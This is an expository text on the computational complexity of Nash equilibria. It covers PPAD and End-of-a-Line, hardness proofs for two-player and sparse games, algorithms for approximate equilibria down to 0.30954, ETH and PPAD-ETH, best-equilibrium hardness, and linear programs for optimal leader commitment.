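The standard problem of this kind is End-of-a-Line. It uses a directed graph in which every vertex has at most one edge coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. We know one vertex where a line starts, and the task is to find another vertex where some line starts or ends. The graph is too large to write out, so the input is a pair of small circuits, one computing the vertex after a given vertex and the other the vertex before it.

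Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gives the formal definition. The input is two circuits $S$ and $P$, for successor and predecessor, each with $m$ bits in and $m$ bits out, such that $P(0^m) = 0^m \neq S(0^m)$. The task is to find a string $x$ such that

$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad \text{or} \quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^m.$$

If $P(S(x)) \neq x$, no proper edge leaves $x$. If $S(P(x)) \neq x$, none enters it.

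With $m = 3$ there are eight vertices. The circuits might describe the line 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a loop between 001 and 010, and two isolated points. The only solution is 110, which we could find by following the line or checking every vertex. With $m = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ vertices. A line may run through most of them even if the circuits are small, and nobody knows a shortcut to the end of such a line.

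PPAD is the class of search problems that we can convert in polynomial time into End-of-a-Line, so that any solution converts back. Papadimitriou defined it in the 1990s, largely to capture the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson algorithm shows that the two-player problem is in PPAD, because its vertices serve as the points in End-of-a-Line and we can quickly compute the next and previous vertices from any given one. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD converts into it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

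### From a line to a game

Papadimitriou conjectured that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. More than ten years later, Daskalakis and colleagues proved it for games with three or more players, and within months Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. The hard part was converting an arbitrary End-of-a-Line instance into a game whose equilibria identify the end of a line. The conversion uses a theorem from topology.

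Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. Nash used this kind of theorem to prove that equilibria exist. One can define a function that moves each dissatisfied player's mixture towards better actions, and its fixed points are the equilibria. The hardness proof goes in the opposite direction, turning lines into functions and those functions into games.

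It begins by drawing the graph inside a three-dimensional cube. Each vertex of the graph gets two sites on the edges of the cube, and each edge of the graph becomes a thin winding tube between sites. Away from the tubes, the function pushes every point in the same default direction. Around the tubes it pushes in three other directions, arranged so that all four directions meet only where a line starts or ends. The pushes can cancel out only where all four meet, so the approximate fixed points are at the ends of lines. The third dimension gives the tubes room to pass one another without crossing.

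An arithmetic circuit can compute this function, and the game reproduces the circuit gate by gate. Each number in the circuit has its own player, who chooses *stop* or *go*, and the probability of *go* represents the number. To multiply, let players $x$ and $y$ go with probabilities $X$ and $Y$. An extra player $w$ gets an expected payoff of $XY$ for stopping and $Z$ for going, where $Z$ is the probability that the output player $z$ goes. Player $z$ gets a higher payoff for doing the opposite of $w$. If $Z > XY$, then $w$ would go, so $z$ would stop and $Z$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $Z < XY$, then $w$ would stop, so $z$ would go and $Z$ would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore $Z = XY$ in any equilibrium.

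Other payoffs produce addition and halving. The probabilities of three players represent a point in the cube, and those of three more represent the function's value at that point. The payoffs make the two sets of probabilities equal in equilibrium, so the point is a fixed point.

The comparison gate is the only one that a game can't fully reproduce. When the two numbers being compared are equal, the game can output any value. This is unavoidable, because a perfect comparison gadget would let us build a game with no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues get around the problem by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results, which introduces a small error.

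The resulting game has a great many players, but each one interacts with only a few others. So three "lawyers" can stand in for them all, each representing a group of players who don't affect one another. A lawyer's action is to pick a client and an action for that client. Lawyers might prefer to put all their probability on their most lucrative clients, so they also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which forces them to spread their probability evenly across their clients.

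Chen and Deng noticed that the construction never needs to multiply two variables, only a variable by a constant. A player's expected payoff in a two-player game is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so it can express a sum or a constant multiple but not a product of two variables. Since the construction doesn't need such products, a two-player game is enough. The result was unexpected, partly because two-player games always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities and games with more players may not.

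Chen, Deng and Teng also showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete when we accept an error that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the table. (Larger errors are different, and the next section covers them.) The simplex method is slow on some inputs, but small random changes to the input make it fast, which helps to explain its success. Roughgarden concludes from the hardness result that no method for finding exact equilibria has this property, if standard complexity assumptions are right.

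### Simple payoffs don't help

The games in this proof are artificial, but equilibria can also be hard to find in games with simple payoffs. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies games where every payoff is 0 or 1 and each player's table has at most three 1s in any row or column. It proves that finding an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, even if a polynomially small error is allowed. A polynomial-time algorithm was already known for games with at most two 1s per row and column.

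The proof turns a PPAD-complete circuit problem into a game with $2n$ players and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Two players then simulate this game, each controlling half of the original players and choosing among $3n + 2$ actions. The last $n + 2$ actions create a kind of matching pennies, which forces both players to spread their probability evenly over the players they simulate. This step needs payoffs as high as 8. The remaining steps lower the highest payoff to 1 while keeping at most three non-zero entries in each row and column, which earlier general methods could not do.

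Some other restrictions do help. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for win-lose games whose graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges, and many kinds of win-lose games with random payoffs can be solved in polynomial time on average. PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular table with 50 actions per player may well be easy to solve.

### The evidence that PPAD is hard

If P = NP, every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. But this could also be true if P ≠ NP, so a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that PPAD problems are hard. One reason to believe they are hard is that people have tried for decades to compute fixed points and equilibria efficiently and have failed. Another is that any algorithm that can only run the circuits $S$ and $P$ provably needs exponentially many runs in the worst case, though an algorithm that also uses the circuits' internal structure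 might be faster.

Cryptography provides evidence that applies to such algorithms. Starting in 2015, researchers showed that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic constructions are secure. The early results relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The security of obfuscation was in doubt at the time. Rosen, Segev and Shahaf (2016), in *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?*, pointed to devastating new attacks on the candidate constructions, then the only known source of hardness for PPAD.

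The evidence that PPAD is hard now rests on a wider range of cryptographic assumptions. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys hardness results for PPAD, including ones based on learning with errors (solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes), on a problem from the Diffie–Hellman family and, in 2026, on a lattice problem called Short Integer Solution. Some of these results need an extra assumption, or need the cryptographic problem to resist attacks that take much longer than polynomial time. Still, a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria would undermine several quite different assumptions at once.

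In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (November 2026), Fleming, Göös and colleagues settled a long-standing open problem by proving that PPAD is hard on average when everyone can query the same random function. They show, without unproven assumptions, how to efficiently generate instances that any solver making polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of solving. Real programs have to replace the random function with a concrete one, though, and this kind of hardness doesn't automatically carry over. Nobody knows whether the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, is enough to make PPAD hard, even in the worst case.

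How much time PPAD problems need is less certain than whether they need more than polynomial time. Rubinstein uses a hypothesis often called PPAD-ETH, under which End-of-a-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ on inputs of size $n$, which is exponential up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) uses the same hypothesis. The better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, was refuted in October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted it run in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This saves less than a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so a saving of the same size for End-of-a-Line would not contradict PPAD-ETH. The refutation is a reason to trust precise running-time hypotheses less, but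 it has little bearing on whether PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

### Whether players would get there

Hardness also matters to anyone who uses Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that if no computer can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, we shouldn't expect a group of people to arrive at one. Roughgarden is more cautious, arguing that having several equilibria already limits what the concept can predict, and that a fast algorithm wouldn't show that players reach an equilibrium, because people don't play games by solving linear programs in their heads.

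Fictitious play is a model of how players might learn, in which each player keeps choosing a best response to the opponent's past action frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which the action frequencies never converge.

*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (2026) conjectures that this kind of failure is general, in that P would equal PPAD if some efficiently computable rule for adjusting strategies always converged to a Nash equilibrium in games without ties. The paper supports this for three families of rules by showing that computing them efficiently would have other unlikely consequences, but the general conjecture is open. Learning leads players to a correlated equilibrium more easily than to a Nash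 equilibrium, and linear programming also finds a correlated equilibrium quickly.

### Three or more players

With three players, support enumeration no longer leads to linear equations, and the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational. In one small game where this happens, each player chooses *in* or *out*.

- Player 1 gets 1 for *in*. For *out*, player 1 gets 8 if both others are in and 0 otherwise.
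- Player 2 gets 2 for *in* if player 1 is in, and 1 if not. For *out*, player 2 gets 4 if player 3 is in and 0 otherwise.
- Player 3 gets 4 for *in* if player 2 is in and 0 otherwise. For *out*, player 3 gets 2 if player 1 is in, and 1 if not.

Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 choose *in*. Player 2 is indifferent when $1 + p = 4r$, and player 3 when $4q = 1 + p$. Whatever $p$ is, players 2 and 3 play a form of matching pennies against each other, so both conditions must hold, and $q = r = (1+p)/4$. Player 1 is indifferent when $8qr = 1$, which becomes $(1+p)^2 = 2$. Player 1 must also mix, because if player 1 always chose *in*, switching to *out* would raise their payoff from 1 to 2, and if player 1 always chose *out*, switching to *in* would raise it from 1/2 to 1. The only equilibrium therefore has $p = \sqrt{2} - 1$, about 0.414, which is irrational even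 though every payoff is a whole number.

The difficulty comes from the product $qr$. In a two-player game, a player's payoff from an action is linear in the opponent's probabilities. With two opponents, the payoff contains products of their probabilities, so the equations become polynomial.

A computer can't write out an irrational probability such as $\sqrt{2} - 1$ in full, so the PPAD-completeness result for three or more players is about approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. An approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for a different class, FIXP, which Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced. FIXP contains problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. If only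 piecewise-linear functions are allowed, the class shrinks to PPAD. This fits the fact that, once we know which strategies each player uses, the equilibrium probabilities solve linear equations in two-player games and polynomial equations in larger ones.

Having more than three players adds little algebraic difficulty. A construction by Bubelis from the 1970s turns any game with more players into a three-player game, and simple algebra recovers a solution of the original from a solution of the new one. The payoff table still grows exponentially with the number of players, since $n$ players with two actions each need $n2^n$ payoffs.

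Some refinements of Nash equilibrium also lose their guarantee of existence at three players. In a quasi-strict equilibrium, every player uses all their best responses. The inspection game's equilibrium is quasi-strict, since both players use both actions. Every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2026) proved in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* that finding one is PPAD-complete, the same complexity class as finding any Nash equilibrium. A game with three or more players may have no quasi-strict equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even when the game is zero-sum.

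## Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, or the best one

Nobody knows a fast method for finding exact Nash equilibria, so people often settle for strategies that leave neither player much to gain by switching. A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, neither player's regret exceeds ε, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Some algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee a regret of at most about 0.31. Others can reach any ε, but their running time grows faster than any polynomial. One can also run a method with no useful guarantee, such as Lemke–Howson with a limit on its steps, and measure the regret of the result, which takes little computation.

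The scaling affects what a guarantee is worth. In the inspection game the leader's payoffs run from −5 to 0 and the follower's from −2 to 1. Scaled, they become:

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | 0.8, 0.67 | 0.6, 0 |
| **No audit** | 1, 0.67 | 0, 1 |

A regret of 0.1 for the leader is 0.5 in the original units, half the cost of an audit. If a missed violation cost 50 instead of 5, a regret of 0.1 would be 5 units, or five times the cost of an audit, and the guarantee would be of little use in deciding whether to audit. A single extreme payoff can weaken any guarantee in this section in the same way.

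### Sampling from an equilibrium nobody has found

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium simple enough to find by search. They start from an exact equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, which exists by Nash's theorem even if nobody can compute it. They draw $k$ actions at random from $x^*$ and let $x$ be the mixture that plays each action in proportion to how often it was drawn. They construct $y$ from $y^*$ in the same way.

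Every row that the row player uses in equilibrium earns the same payoff $v$ against $y^*$, and no row earns more. A row's payoff against $y$ is an average over $k$ random draws from $y^*$, so for large $k$ it is close to the row's payoff against $y^*$. If the two payoffs differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every row, then every row in $x$ earns at least $v - \varepsilon/2$ against $y$ and no row earns more than $v + \varepsilon/2$, so the row player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The same argument bounds the column player's regret.

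How large must $k$ be? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, says that one row's average is more than $\varepsilon/2$ too high with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$, and likewise for too low. With $n$ actions per player there are $4n$ such ways to fail, so the chance that none occurs is positive once

$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

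A good pair of samples therefore exists. We can find one without knowing $(x^*, y^*)$ by trying every pair of mixtures that $k$ draws could produce and computing the regrets of each pair. There are at most $n^{2k}$ pairs, so the search takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

For 100 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 1,200 draws. The theorem in the 2003 paper has a larger constant, $12\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, which gives about 5,500. With 1,200 draws, there are about $10^{150}$ possible mixtures for each player and $10^{301}$ pairs to search. Exact support enumeration, itself infeasible, has only about $10^{60}$ pairs of supports to try. The sampling argument limits how many actions a player needs only when the number of draws $k$ is smaller than the number of actions $n$. At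 this accuracy, that requires more than about 1,800 actions, which makes the search far too large to run. The result is important mainly because it limits how hard the approximate problem can be.

### Three steps to one half

A much cheaper algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees a regret of at most 1/2.

1. Pick any row strategy $x$.
2. Find a column $y$ that is a best response to $x$.
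3. Find a row $r$ that is a best response to $y$. The row player plays $x$ half the time and $r$ half the time, and the column player plays $y$.

The row player plays $r$ half the time and loses nothing then, because $r$ is a best response to $y$. The other half of the time they play $x$ and lose at most 1, the whole payoff range, so their regret is at most 1/2. The column player cannot gain by leaving $y$ when the row player uses $x$, and can gain at most 1 when the row player uses $r$, so their regret is also at most 1/2.

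In the inspection game, if the leader starts with Audit, the follower complies, and the leader's best response to that is No audit. The leader ends up auditing half the time while the follower always complies, with regrets of 0.1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. If the leader starts with No audit, the follower always violates, and the regrets are 0.3 and 0.17. Both results are better than the guarantee, but neither is close to the exact equilibrium, in which the leader audits a third of the time and the follower violates a quarter of the time.

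### From 0.5 to 0.30954

Later algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.382, 0.364 and, in 2008, 0.3393, which Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached by a new route. It took fifteen years for Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis to get from there to 1/3. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, brought it down to about 0.30954 in October 2026. (Most of these guarantees include an extra error δ, which the user can make as small as they like by allowing more time.)

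Tsaknakis and Spirakis adjust a pair of strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' regrets, stopping when no direction reduces it further. The regret may still be large at that point. But the linear program that shows no direction reduces it also gives each player a second strategy, which is nearly a best response to the opponent's current one. If each player mixes their two strategies in suitable proportions, the larger regret is at most 0.3393. Deligkas and colleagues lowered this bound to 1/3 by adding further best responses to the mix. In some games these two algorithms do no better than their guarantees, so a sharper analysis couldn't lower the bounds.

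Li and Li keep the downhill walk and change what follows. Their main addition fixes one player's strategy and chooses the other's to make the larger regret as small as possible. With the row strategy $x$ fixed, this is a linear program in the column strategy $y$:

$$\text{minimise } h \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \ge u_1(k, y) - u_1(x, y) \text{ for every row } k, \quad h \ge \max_\ell u_2(x, \ell) - u_2(x, y).$$

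The maximum in the last constraint doesn't depend on $y$, so the program is linear. In the inspection game, if the leader keeps the even mixture from the three-step method, the program's solution is for the follower to violate with probability 3/17. This lowers the larger regret from 0.1 to 1/34, or about 0.03.

The complete algorithm starts where the downhill walk ends, when each player has a current strategy and a second, nearly best-responding one. It fixes one player's second strategy and solves the linear program for the opponent's strategy. The program's dual solution gives the first player another strategy, and the algorithm fixes that one and solves again. Doing this for both players gives four candidate pairs. A fifth comes from mixing each player's current and second strategies in proportions that minimise the larger of the two players' regrets. The algorithm returns the candidate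 with the lowest regret.

Each of Li and Li's linear programs gives an inequality that involves both players' payoffs and holds against every alternative strategy of the player it optimises, whereas a best response only limits what one player could earn against one fixed opponent. To prove the guarantee, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have regret above some number $r$ and substitute the strategies into these inequalities. This leaves a finite list of inequalities in a few numbers, however many actions the game has, and they can't all hold if $r$ is above about 0.30954.

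OpenAI Codex, an AI coding agent, did much of this work. It proposed and refined the candidate algorithms, stated the properties of their parts and developed the proof. The two optimisation steps came from earlier research that Li and Li took part in. So did LegoNE, a framework that builds such algorithms from standard parts and automatically computes their worst-case guarantees. The project was prompted by an email from Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reports a guarantee of 1/3 minus $7.5 \times 10^{-45}$.

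In a symmetric game, the players have the same actions and mirrored payoffs. For these games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a separate polynomial-time algorithm that also achieves an approximation error below 1/3, with both players using the same mixed strategy.

A player with a regret of 0.1 could still be playing a terrible action 10% of the time. A well-supported approximate equilibrium rules this out by requiring every action in use to have a payoff within ε of the best. The sampling argument already gives one, but the best polynomial-time guarantee the same paper lists for all two-player games is ε = 1/2.

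### How low can the guarantee go?

If PPAD-ETH is true, polynomial-time guarantees can't get arbitrarily close to zero, and the sampling search is close to the best possible. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under this assumption, there is some constant ε for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes at least $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$ time. The sampling search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ time at a constant ε.

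The proof turns an End-of-a-Line problem of size $m$ into a game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions per player. Since $m$ is about $(\log N)^2$, the $2^m$ steps needed for the original problem become $N^{\log N}$ steps for the game. Earlier constructions drew the line through neighbouring points of a cube. They showed that it is hard to find a solution that is nearly right in every coordinate, but didn't cover solutions that are badly wrong in a small fraction of them. Rubinstein replaced the points with codewords of an error-correcting code, so that successive points differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. Strategies that get a small fraction of the coordinates wrong then still identify a point. Each action can encode only about $\sqrt m$ bits, so Rubinstein also needed proofs that one can check by reading only a small part.

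Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is unlikely to be PPAD-complete for any constant ε. If it were, the quasi-polynomial search would solve every PPAD problem in quasi-polynomial time, which would contradict PPAD-ETH.

Rubinstein proved only that a suitable constant exists. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for errors between that constant and 0.30954. The threshold is known for generalized circuits, the networks of arithmetic gates that underlie many PPAD-hardness proofs. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, show that finding approximate solutions is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and can be done in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more.

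### The refutation of ETH

PPAD-ETH is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, says that for some $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponent is proportional to $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is below $cn$ for every $c > 0$ once $n$ is large enough. OpenAI published its algorithm with a proof in the proof checker Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because rewriting them as 3-SAT creates too many variables.

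*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm with a small example. Take three variables and two clauses, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Give each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise, multiply the scores, and add up over all assignments to get 5. Now replace variable 2 in the second clause with $(1-T)$ times variable 2 plus $T$ times variable 3. The sum becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the clauses no longer share a variable, so the sum is a product of two small counts, 3 and 1. From the value and slope there, we can follow the line back to $T = 0$ and recover the 5. For large formulas the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the main difficulty is finding enough values of $T$ at which the formula nearly splits into small groups.

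The gain has no practical effect. OpenAI's preprint gives no constant for the exponent, and Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the general bound would improve on trying every assignment only for more than about $10^{126}$ variables.

A saving this small doesn't contradict PPAD-ETH (see the previous section). The tilde in its bound of $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ steps lets the exponent be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$, and the new algorithm saves a factor of less than $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. An algorithm with an exponent of $n^{0.99}$, however, would refute PPAD-ETH.

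The new algorithm probably applies even to End-of-a-Line. This is an inference from the standard way of writing circuits as 3-SAT formulas, in which the number of variables is proportional to the number of gates. If it is right, a stricter PPAD-ETH, with a plain $2^{\Omega(n)}$ for circuits of $n$ gates, is false, and Rubinstein's lower bound is unaffected only because it assumes the weaker $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$.

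### PCP for PPAD

The PCP theorem, a central result about NP, implies that for some problems it is hard to satisfy even most of the constraints. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed a counterpart for PPAD, about games with many players who each have two actions and at most three opponents. They conjectured that for some constants ε and δ it is PPAD-hard to find strategies in which all but a fraction δ of the players have regret at most ε. The original conjecture also requires the conversion from End-of-a-Line to be almost linear in size, so that running-time bounds carry over with little loss. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) and Deng and colleagues both note that OpenAI has announced a proof of this original form.

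The constants ε and δ can't be arbitrary, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos identify values at which the version for generalized circuits can't be PPAD-hard unless PPAD equals P.

In September 2026 Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used the conjecture together with PPAD-ETH to work out how the cost of a two-player equilibrium depends on ε. The lower bound is

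$$N^{\left((\log N)/\varepsilon^2\right)^{1-o(1)}}$$

for games with $N$ actions per player, when ε shrinks as $N$ grows but stays well above $1/\sqrt N$. This matches the sampling search in its dependence on ε as well as on $N$. With OpenAI's proof in hand, the bound should rest on PPAD-ETH alone, though this again is an inference.

Earlier methods gave only $1/\varepsilon$ in the exponent. They start from a many-player game with $m$ players on each side and have two new players each control one side. Each action of a new player consists of a block of $k$ old players and a choice of action for each of them. Two random blocks have about $k^2/m$ interactions between them, so payoffs are scaled down by that factor, and an error of $\varepsilon$ hides them unless $k$ is at least about $\sqrt{\varepsilon m}$. The number of actions $N$ is $2^k$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so $m$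 is about $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon$.

Golowich gives the two players blocks of different sizes, $t$ and about $m/t$. Listing every combination of moves for the larger block would take too many actions, so the construction uses a much smaller set that can still represent every mixture once the mixture is shrunk towards the centre. Payoffs then scale as $t/\sqrt m$, so $t$ need only be about $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, and $m$ becomes $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon^2$. Golowich generated the paper's results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol ultra.

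PCP for PPAD also has consequences outside ordinary games. Hylland–Zeckhauser models allocate items such as places on courses through an artificial market. PCP for PPAD extends a hardness result for these models from an error that shrinks with the size of the problem to a constant error. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses PCP for PPAD to show that correlated equilibria can be hard to find, at an error that shrinks only polynomially, in games where each strategy set is defined by linear inequalities. For ordinary payoff tables, linear programming finds correlated equilibria quickly.

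### More players

The polynomial-time guarantees get worse with more players. For three players the best is 1/2, which LegoNE produced. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha showed how to turn a guarantee of $\alpha$ for some number of players into $1/(2-\alpha)$ for one more player. Starting from 1/2, this gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 4/5 for six, approaching the trivial guarantee of 1, which every set of strategies meets.

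Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this deterioration is unavoidable, assuming PPAD-ETH. For every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players, depending on ε but not on how many actions they have, at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. The result still holds if the strategies only have to satisfy some fixed fraction of the players.

The proof takes a game $G$ and builds a larger game in which even a crude approximate equilibrium yields a good approximate equilibrium of $G$. Each player picks a sequence of action combinations from $G$, one for each of several rounds. In every round, a filter scores the combinations by how well their actions do against the overall mix and cuts down the low-scoring ones. A player gets 1 if the filter never removes their sequence and 0 otherwise. Because the filter removes a fixed share in each round, the average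 payoff is tiny whatever the players do.

If in some round nearly all the remaining combinations score close to the maximum, their mix is an approximate equilibrium of $G$. If that never happens, every round has more low-scoring combinations than the filter can remove, so a player who always picks the top-scoring combination is almost sure to survive and would get nearly 1 instead of almost nothing. With enough rounds and players, the players' average regret is then close to 1, which is too high for an approximate equilibrium with any fixed ε below 1. Generative AI tools helped Deng and colleagues find and simplify this proof.

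If a single guarantee below 1 were achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players, then every positive guarantee would be too, including in two-player games. This implication holds without any assumption about PPAD.

### The equilibrium with the highest total payoff

All of this concerns finding some equilibrium, but the players may care which one they get. In the game where two people choose between the opera and the football, the mixed equilibrium has a total payoff of 4/3 and each of the others has a total of 3. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is harder in the worst case than finding an arbitrary one.

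Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that the exact problem is NP-hard. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a construction that shows why, starting from a logical formula with $n$ variables. Both players choose from the same list of actions, which contains every literal (a variable or its negation), every variable, every clause and one fallback action. The payoffs are as follows.

- Two literals that don't contradict each other pay both players $n-1$.
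- A player who names a variable gets $n$ against a literal, or 0 if the literal belongs to that variable.
- A player who names a clause gets $n$ against a literal, or 0 if the literal appears in that clause.
- The fallback pays $n-1$ against anything else. If both players fall back, each gets a tiny positive amount, and a player who does anything else against the fallback gets 0.
- Every other combination pays a player $n-4$.

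If some assignment satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly over the assignment's $n$ true literals and get $n-1$ each. A player who switched to naming a variable would pick the one in the opponent's literal with probability $1/n$, for an expected payoff of exactly $n-1$. Naming a clause does no better, since every clause contains at least one true literal.

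Conversely, in any equilibrium where the players don't both fall back, each must get at least $n-1$, which is possible only if they play literals that never contradict each other. These literals must also cover every variable and every clause, because otherwise the opponent would gain by naming one that was missing. They therefore form a satisfying assignment. If the formula has none, the only equilibrium is for both players to fall back, with a total payoff close to zero. Even a rough estimate of the highest total payoff is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

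This construction relies on gains of about 1 in a payoff range of $n$, which are too small to matter when a constant ε is allowed. The problem is easier for approximate equilibria. In the sampling argument, each player's payoff stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of its value in the original equilibrium, so the same quasi-polynomial search finds an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best exact equilibrium's.

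Hazan and Krauthgamer linked the approximate problem to finding a small hidden clique in a random graph. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) then proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with a high total payoff could be used to solve SAT in time $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n)}$, where the tilde again hides logarithmic factors.

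At the time, a polynomial-time algorithm for the best approximate equilibrium would have refuted ETH. ETH is now known to be false, but such an algorithm would still be a huge advance, because it would solve SAT in roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ time, far faster than the 2026 algorithms. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants and hidden factors, its exponent $\sqrt n$ would be 100, while theirs, $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, is about 7,300.

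Braverman and colleagues also concluded that any algorithm running in time $n^{o(\log n)}$ would refute ETH. This is no longer a reason to rule out such an algorithm, because it would give a slightly subexponential algorithm for SAT, and those now exist. Brunner and colleagues propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and the 2026 algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. They don't discuss equilibria, but applying their method to the game of Braverman and colleagues suggests that finding a good approximate equilibrium would still take longer than $N^{(\log N)^{1-c}}$ for every constant $c >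 0$, where $N$ is the number of actions.

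## Finding the best commitment against one follower

With a single follower and a payoff table written out in full, a leader can find the best commitment by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. This is much easier than finding the best Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast way to find even an arbitrary Nash equilibrium.

### One linear program for each reply

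Against a known mixture, the follower always has a pure best response, and if it has several, the strong tie-breaking rule has it pick the one the leader prefers. The leader can therefore compute, for each follower action, the highest payoff it can get while keeping that action a best response, and then choose the best of these results. Conitzer and Sandholm published this method in 2006.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the leader's payoff and $b_{ij}$ the follower's when the leader plays row $i$ and the follower plays column $j$. The program for column $j$ is

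$$\text{maximise } \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i b_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i b_{ik} \text{ for every other column } k, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

If the leader has $m$ actions and the follower has $n$, there are $n$ programs. Each has $m$ variables, $n-1$ constraints that make column $j$ a best response, one that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $m$ that keep them from being negative. A 100-by-100 table needs 100 programs with 100 variables and 200 constraints each. Each program takes polynomial time to solve, so the whole method does too. If no mixture makes a column a best response, that column's program has no solution and the leader can skip it.

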